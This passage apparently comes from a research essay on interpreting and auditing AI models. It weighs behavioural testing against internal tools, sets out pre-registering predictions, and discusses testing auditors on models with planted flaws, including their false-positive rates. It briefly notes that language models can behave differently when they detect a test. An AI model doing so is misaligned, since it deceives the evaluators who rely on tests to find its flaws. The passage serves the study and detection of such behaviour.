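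Others would rely mainly on testing behaviour. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the mere presence of an explanation can make people trust a system too much, and recommends making users verify the answer, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. The audits of the stroke models and of Gemma's coding error support this view, because queries and edited prompts were enough to find the cause. Weather forecasting supports it too, because services can trust models that nobody can interpret by checking their forecasts against the weather every day.

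Behavioural testing is weakest in rare or new conditions, as outcome checks were in the four sciences. Eleven sound platforms, for example, had provided little evidence about the risk to Sleipner A. Language models can also behave differently when they detect a test, which storms and proteins do not. Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case for examining a model's internals, and a partial tool was enough there, without a full account of how the model works. The evidence therefore supports using behavioural tests wherever possible, and internal tools mainly where those tests are in doubt.

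### If the goal is to detect errors

People who use an interpretation to find errors should write down what it implies for a new input before they run the model, because otherwise they can fit a story to almost any list of features. Someone who saw Haiku's answer of 91 in the 36 + 59 test before working out that the graph implied 92 could easily have counted the test as a success. It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as success. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false only if the change was 15 points or less. They also compared each tool with a predictor that had seen only the conversation, since a correct prediction is weak evidence for a tool if it could be made from the conversation alone.

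An interpretation also needs stated limits on where it holds, which researchers usually have to measure. The limits should specify the model, because Szablewski and colleagues found that switching to another base model sometimes changed the ranking of training methods by how easily tools found the quirk. The limits should also specify the kinds of prompt and how much of the computation can go unexplained before the interpretation is no longer usable. For example, a researcher might claim that a graph explains how Haiku adds two-digit numbers whenever features supply at least 80% of the input to the answer. Software could then warn the user when a prompt falls outside those limits, much as the message about the unusual apartment did. Researchers could also train their replacement model twice and distrust any explanation that appears in only one of the two.

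Finally, tools need to be tested both on models with planted errors and on models with nothing wrong. Liu and Yang's auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on unflawed models. Suppose 5 in every 100 models had a serious flaw, and the auditor reported a problem in 96% of those and 88% of the rest. It would flag about 88 models, and only about 5 of them would be seriously flawed. The auditor's list was still useful, because it nearly always put the planted flaw first and many of the extra reports described real but tiny irregularities. But 60% of the reports that could be checked failed a check fixed in advance, and someone would have to sort through them.

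Researchers should plant errors in several ways, because a tool may work only on errors planted in one way, and they should not tell auditors what kind of error to look for. Some auditors should be people, because people and agents may use the same evidence differently. The tests should also count the errors that auditors miss because a tool directs their attention elsewhere, as the Sleipner software did. Honesty steering had this effect on the agent in *AuditBench*, and only the comparison with ordinary chat revealed it.
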